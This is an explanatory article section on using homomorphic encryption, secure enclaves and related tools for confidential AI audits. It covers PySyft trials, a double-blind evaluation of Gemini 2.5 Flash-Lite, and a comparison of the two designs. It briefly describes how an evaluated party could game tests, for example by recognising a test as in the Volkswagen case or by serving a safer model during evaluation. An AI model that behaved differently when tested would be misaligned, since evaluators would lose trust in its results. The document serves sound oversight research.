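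The server can construct a proof about the plaintexts while they remain encrypted. This can be faster, but checking the proof requires the secret key, and the method doesn't work with CKKS. Yeoh and colleagues add that it leaks at least one bit of the plaintext. Customers who trust the hardware can use a secure enclave's attestation instead, which requires far less computation.

Some critics object that secret computation makes wrongdoing harder to find. Trask and colleagues themselves warn that privacy tools can reduce accountability and leave systems more vulnerable to money laundering, voter manipulation and discrimination. Lycklama and colleagues give the example of banks that jointly train a credit-scoring model. Secure computation protects the banks' customers and trade secrets, but it also hides the training from anyone who needs to check whether the model is fair.

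The audit can also take place under encryption. Trask and colleagues describe an auditor who learns only the results of specific tests, together with evidence that the tests ran correctly. Lycklama and colleagues built a system for this called Arc, which uses MPC instead of HE. A bank could train on one set of data and show the auditor another, so Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt that ties each prediction to the model and the training data behind it. A customer can use the receipt to request an audit later, and the audit detects any data that doesn't match. Arc can also identify a participant who sabotages the audit by dropping out.

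This reply is convincing for any question an auditor can write as a program. It is weaker for open-ended investigations, where an examiner reading the accounts might notice something nobody thought to test for. Each test result also reveals a little about the data, so an encrypted audit still needs output privacy.

### Flow governance

With ordinary HE, whoever holds the secret key decides what to decrypt. In the survey, the teacher can decrypt any ciphertext they obtain, including yours. If the teacher also runs the server, they can read every age. They could also ignore any privacy budget.

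Threshold decryption divides this power by splitting the key. A simplified form of the learning with errors (LWE) encryption shows how. All arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, so that 1,321 becomes 321. A ciphertext consists of two numbers, a and b, where

b = a × s + e + 500m

Here s is the secret key, e is a small error and m is the bit to encrypt. To decrypt, the keyholder subtracts a × s from b. A result near 500 means m is 1, and a result near 0 means m is 0.

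Suppose s is 321, a is 7, e is 3 and m is 1, so b is 750. The teacher, the students' union and the university hold key shares of 500, 700 and 121, which add up to 1,321 and wrap round to 321. Each party multiplies its share by 7, wraps the product round and announces the result. The three results are 500, 900 and 847, which add up to 247 after wrapping round. 750 − 247 is 503, so the bit is 1, and the parties have found it without putting the key back together. In a real scheme, the key is a long list of numbers, and each party adds a small error to its announcement so that the others can't work out its share.

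All three parties have to take part, so each has a veto, but the data is lost if any of them loses its share. With a two-of-three scheme, the data survives the loss of one share. The scheme hides the key as the height of a random straight line at zero and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, while one point reveals nothing about the key. OpenMined notes that both HE and MPC can work with such thresholds. Honeycrisp's committee also generates the key jointly, so no single device ever holds all of it.

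Even with homomorphic encryption, the keyholders cannot tell an encrypted average from an encrypted age. Without proof of how the server produced a ciphertext, they could approve the decryption of one person's age by mistake. To enforce the privacy budget, they also have to count the answers they release.

Trask and colleagues use MPC as their example of technical flow governance. MPC fits because the parties hold pieces of the data itself, so no computation can go ahead unless enough of them take part. With HE, anyone who has the ciphertexts and the evaluation keys can compute whatever they like, and the keyholders control only decryption. Threshold decryption is itself a small MPC, in which the parties combine their secret shares to produce a plaintext. Neither tool helps if the parties collude, so both depend on the choice of parties as well as the mathematics.

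The table shows what HE provides for each goal and which tools can supply the rest.

| Goal | What HE provides | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Hides inputs and intermediate values from a server without the secret key | Verifiable HE, if a dishonest server can learn how results decrypt |
| Output privacy | No guarantee, but lets a server add noise to a total it can't read | Differential privacy and a privacy budget |
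| Input verification | Nothing | Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs about the encrypted inputs |
| Output verification | Nothing | Verifiable HE, or an enclave's attestation |
| Flow governance | Gives the keyholder sole control over decryption | Threshold decryption, or MPC for the whole computation |

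## The framework applied to AI audits and evaluations

In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues applied the five goals to AI governance. Their main example is an outside researcher who wants to test a company's model for bias or dangerous abilities. If the company publishes the model, anyone can test it, but they can also copy and misuse it. The company can instead offer an API, which lets outsiders send prompts and receive answers while the model stays on the company's servers.

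An API limits what the researcher can take away, but it leaves several of the goals unmet. Input privacy would let the researcher run agreed tests on the model without getting a copy. Output privacy would stop the researcher from reconstructing the model from its answers. Input verification would let the company prove which version of the model the researcher tested, and output verification would let it prove that it ran the researcher's exact test. Flow governance could require several parties, such as a funding body and a group that represents vulnerable people, to approve each use of an especially sensitive model.

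Bluemke and colleagues describe four other uses: checking that a deployed model is the one auditors approved, monitoring a model's safety without reading users' conversations, sharing control of a model among several parties, and keeping a common record of which models have passed which groups' tests. They list homomorphic encryption (HE) only among the tools for input privacy and do not name it in describing any of the five uses.

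### From encrypted digits to recommendation systems

OpenMined has tried to put the framework into practice with PySyft, an open-source Python library for analysing data that stays on someone else's computer. An early version used HE. In *Syft 0.5*, Hall, Jay and colleagues (2021) consider one person with an image of a handwritten digit and another with a neural network that recognises digits. Neither wants to hand theirs over. The image's owner runs the first layers of the network, encrypts the resulting numbers with CKKS and sends them to the network's owner, who runs the remaining layers on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer.

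The time this takes depends on where the network is split. When the network's owner kept the last two layers and the squaring step between them, the encrypted part took 4.17 seconds on a laptop processor. When the owner kept only the last layer, the time fell to 97 milliseconds and the ciphertext shrank by about half. Most of this speedup came from giving the image's owner almost the whole network, and Hall and colleagues warn that sharing too many layers exposes the network to theft.

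HE provided only input privacy in this design. Hall and colleagues trained the network with differential privacy, so that repeated queries would reveal little about its training data, and used digital credentials to establish who was taking part. For output verification, they relied on the authority that had vouched for the network's owner, and they conceded that this "isn't fine-grained trust".

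PySyft's first large trial with outside companies protected data in a different way. Governments and internet companies formed the Christchurch Call to fight terrorist content online after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes a Christchurch Call project that ended in November 2023. Four outside researchers studied the recommendation systems of Dailymotion and LinkedIn without seeing the underlying records. Each company kept its data on its own server and gave the researchers invented data with the same structure for writing their code. PySyft ran their queries on the real data and added noise for differential privacy, within a privacy budget set by each company.

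Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that researchers who studied Dailymotion's algorithm found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner name five technologies behind OpenMined's software, and homomorphic encryption is not among them.

HE would have added nothing to the Dailymotion study. The company that owned the data also ran the computation, so there was nobody to hide the inputs from. The study's weak point was input verification. Beers and Toner say it used OpenMined's simplest setup, and OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* warns that in this setup the auditor has to trust the company to supply genuine data. For audits that combine secrets from several parties, the same tutorial recommends a secure enclave, or secure multi-party computation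 (MPC) for anyone who doesn't trust enclaves.

### When the test is secret too

Dailymotion could read the researchers' code before approving it. This would be a problem for an evaluator whose test questions are themselves secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

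P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the owner also needs some of the evaluator's private information (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, an evaluator may need to inspect a model's internal workings, while the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The owner can get that assurance most easily by watching the evaluator's prompts.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test prompts private. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without being able to solve new ones. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves be dangerous. A company that knows how an evaluator scores a test can also improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would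 not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried to protect both sides of an evaluation. In place of a secret model and secret test data, the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Both went into a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Both sides approved the code together on a call. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

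The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but it did not test this with real secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that the trial covered only a benchmark and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers).

In March 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced a research agreement with OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, but the announcement does not commit the agency to enclaves, HE or any other particular tool.

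### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

The first evaluation with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two organisations tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts.

One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is trying to make outside audits of leading AI companies "effective and universal". AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chat systems on how they respond to hazardous requests. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute,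 used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

The evaluation ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave made up of an Intel processor and one H100. An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt all of the enclave's memory.

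The enclave then has to show what software it is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the machine computes its fingerprint (a short number that changes if the software changes). The signed list of fingerprints is the attestation. Before sending any data, each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The comparison is useful only if outsiders know which source code produced each fingerprint. The design therefore requires reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file.

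These steps protect one customer from a cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. If both could read all the code, they could agree on a program that released only the result. But the developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's grading code may too.

Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers can go on the list, but one that sends data over a network can't. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but can be confident that it can't send the prompts out. PySyft runs the code only after both sides have approved it, and they decide beforehand who will receive the result. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special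 power.

The paper gives no scores for Gemini. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its own prompts and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot therefore provides public evidence about the method but none about the model's safety. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA's earlier tests of the H100. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

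The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. The setup also fell short of the design in three ways:

- Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and could not be replaced in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
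- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected fingerprints.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The assurance that Google could not read the prompts therefore rested partly on trust in Google. It was still stronger than under the usual arrangement, in which the company receives the prompts in readable form. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and no-logging rules had long kept such prompts confidential, but an evaluator has no technical means of checking that a company follows them.

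### The same evaluation under homomorphic encryption

With HE, the developer would run its model on encrypted prompts and return answers that only the evaluator could decrypt. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no work on cryptographic guarantees that a developer does not log an evaluator's prompts. HE would make such a guarantee unnecessary, because the developer could log only ciphertexts.

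OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists HE first among technologies that have promised this kind of collaboration for decades, but the pilot did not use HE. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not compare the two designs. The comparison in the table and the paragraphs after it is therefore inferred from how the tools work, except for the published timings and the findings credited to named researchers.

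| Goal | Enclave | HE |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Hides prompts and weights, if the hardware is sound and the approved code doesn't leak | Hides prompts without trust in hardware, and the weights stay with the developer |
| Output privacy | Approved code can restrict what leaves the enclave | The evaluator can read everything it decrypts |
| Input verification | Approved code can take a fingerprint of the weights | Nothing to show which weights the developer used |
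| Output verification | Attestation identifies the program | Nothing, unless the developer adds a proof |
| Flow governance | The code runs only if both sides approve | The developer can refuse to compute, and only the evaluator can decrypt |

HE's clear advantage is input privacy. No chip maker or cloud provider could expose the prompts, even by colluding with the developer. The risk that someone later breaks the encryption matters little for an ordinary benchmark, which needs to stay secret only until the evaluator replaces the questions. Prompts about biological weapons might have to stay secret for decades, which is harder to promise after the lattice results of November 2026.

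HE's main weakness is that the developer could run a safer model than the one it sells. Encrypted prompts would reveal the test, since ordinary customers would presumably send readable ones. An enclave can record a fingerprint of the weights that produced the answers, but showing that customers get the same weights would require a matching attestation from the developer's public service. Under HE, the developer could commit to a fingerprint and prove that it used the matching weights, but such proofs take minutes even for tiny networks. Even an honest developer would be testing a slightly altered model, because CKKS requires approximations.

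Long answers are also difficult, because the model needs each token before it can produce the next. Under HE, the developer can't read the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The developer could choose a token under encryption, which adds computation, or return the encrypted scores and let the evaluator choose. The scores would help evaluators by making results more precise for the same number of prompts. But Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers have used such scores to work out undisclosed details of a model, including the width of its internal layers. They suggest that legal agreements could limit this risk.

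HE is too slow for most current evaluations. At TurboFHE's best speed for Llama-3-8B, 21.6 seconds per token, 1,000 prompts with 100-token answers would take 25 days, although reusing intermediate results should shorten this. In an enclave with 5% overhead, a one-hour evaluation would take 63 minutes. Multiple-choice tests are more realistic for HE because each answer needs only one token, so 1,000 questions would take six hours. But tests like AILuminate require written answers, and many commercial models are much larger than Llama-3-8B.

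For now, an enclave is the better choice for a double-blind evaluation of a large model. HE could suit a short multiple-choice test of a small model if the evaluator won't trust the hardware and has some other assurance about which model is running. AI verification researchers are also looking mainly at other tools. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, which covered confidential computing (the use of enclaves), zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analogue sensors and formal verification.

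### Objections to private evaluations

Some people would prefer evaluations to be open, because the public can't judge whether a test is any good if nobody outside can see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, or that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive areas. Accreditation would help, but the public would then have to trust the accrediting body, which is the recursive oversight problem again. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to ensure that the results are useful when companies do let evaluators in.

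Keeping a test secret from the company can also make an evaluation worse. After an outside group tested one of Anthropic's models, the company's staff said that they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give evaluators more information about its model without seeing their test. The evaluators might still spend time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they would keep their independence. This trade-off seems reasonable for checking the company's claims but poor for finding as many faults as possible before release.

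Even with better tools, a company may still refuse an audit. Beers and Toner observe that in OpenMined's projects up to that point, owners of AI systems could refuse any research question, and argue that the law should sometimes require them to cooperate. Such laws have begun to appear. MINT Research reports that from 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. AVERI has argued that rules of this kind require security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them.

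There are also doubts about enclaves themselves. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. An attestation identifies the code inside an enclave but can't guarantee that the code is safe, so the incident doesn't show that an enclave's hardware failed. Miller explains how auditors can compare attestations with the fingerprints of public source code, and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. The proprietary code in the Gemini pilot would have limited such a check. Under HE, faulty or malicious code on the provider's server could leak the prompts only as ciphertexts.
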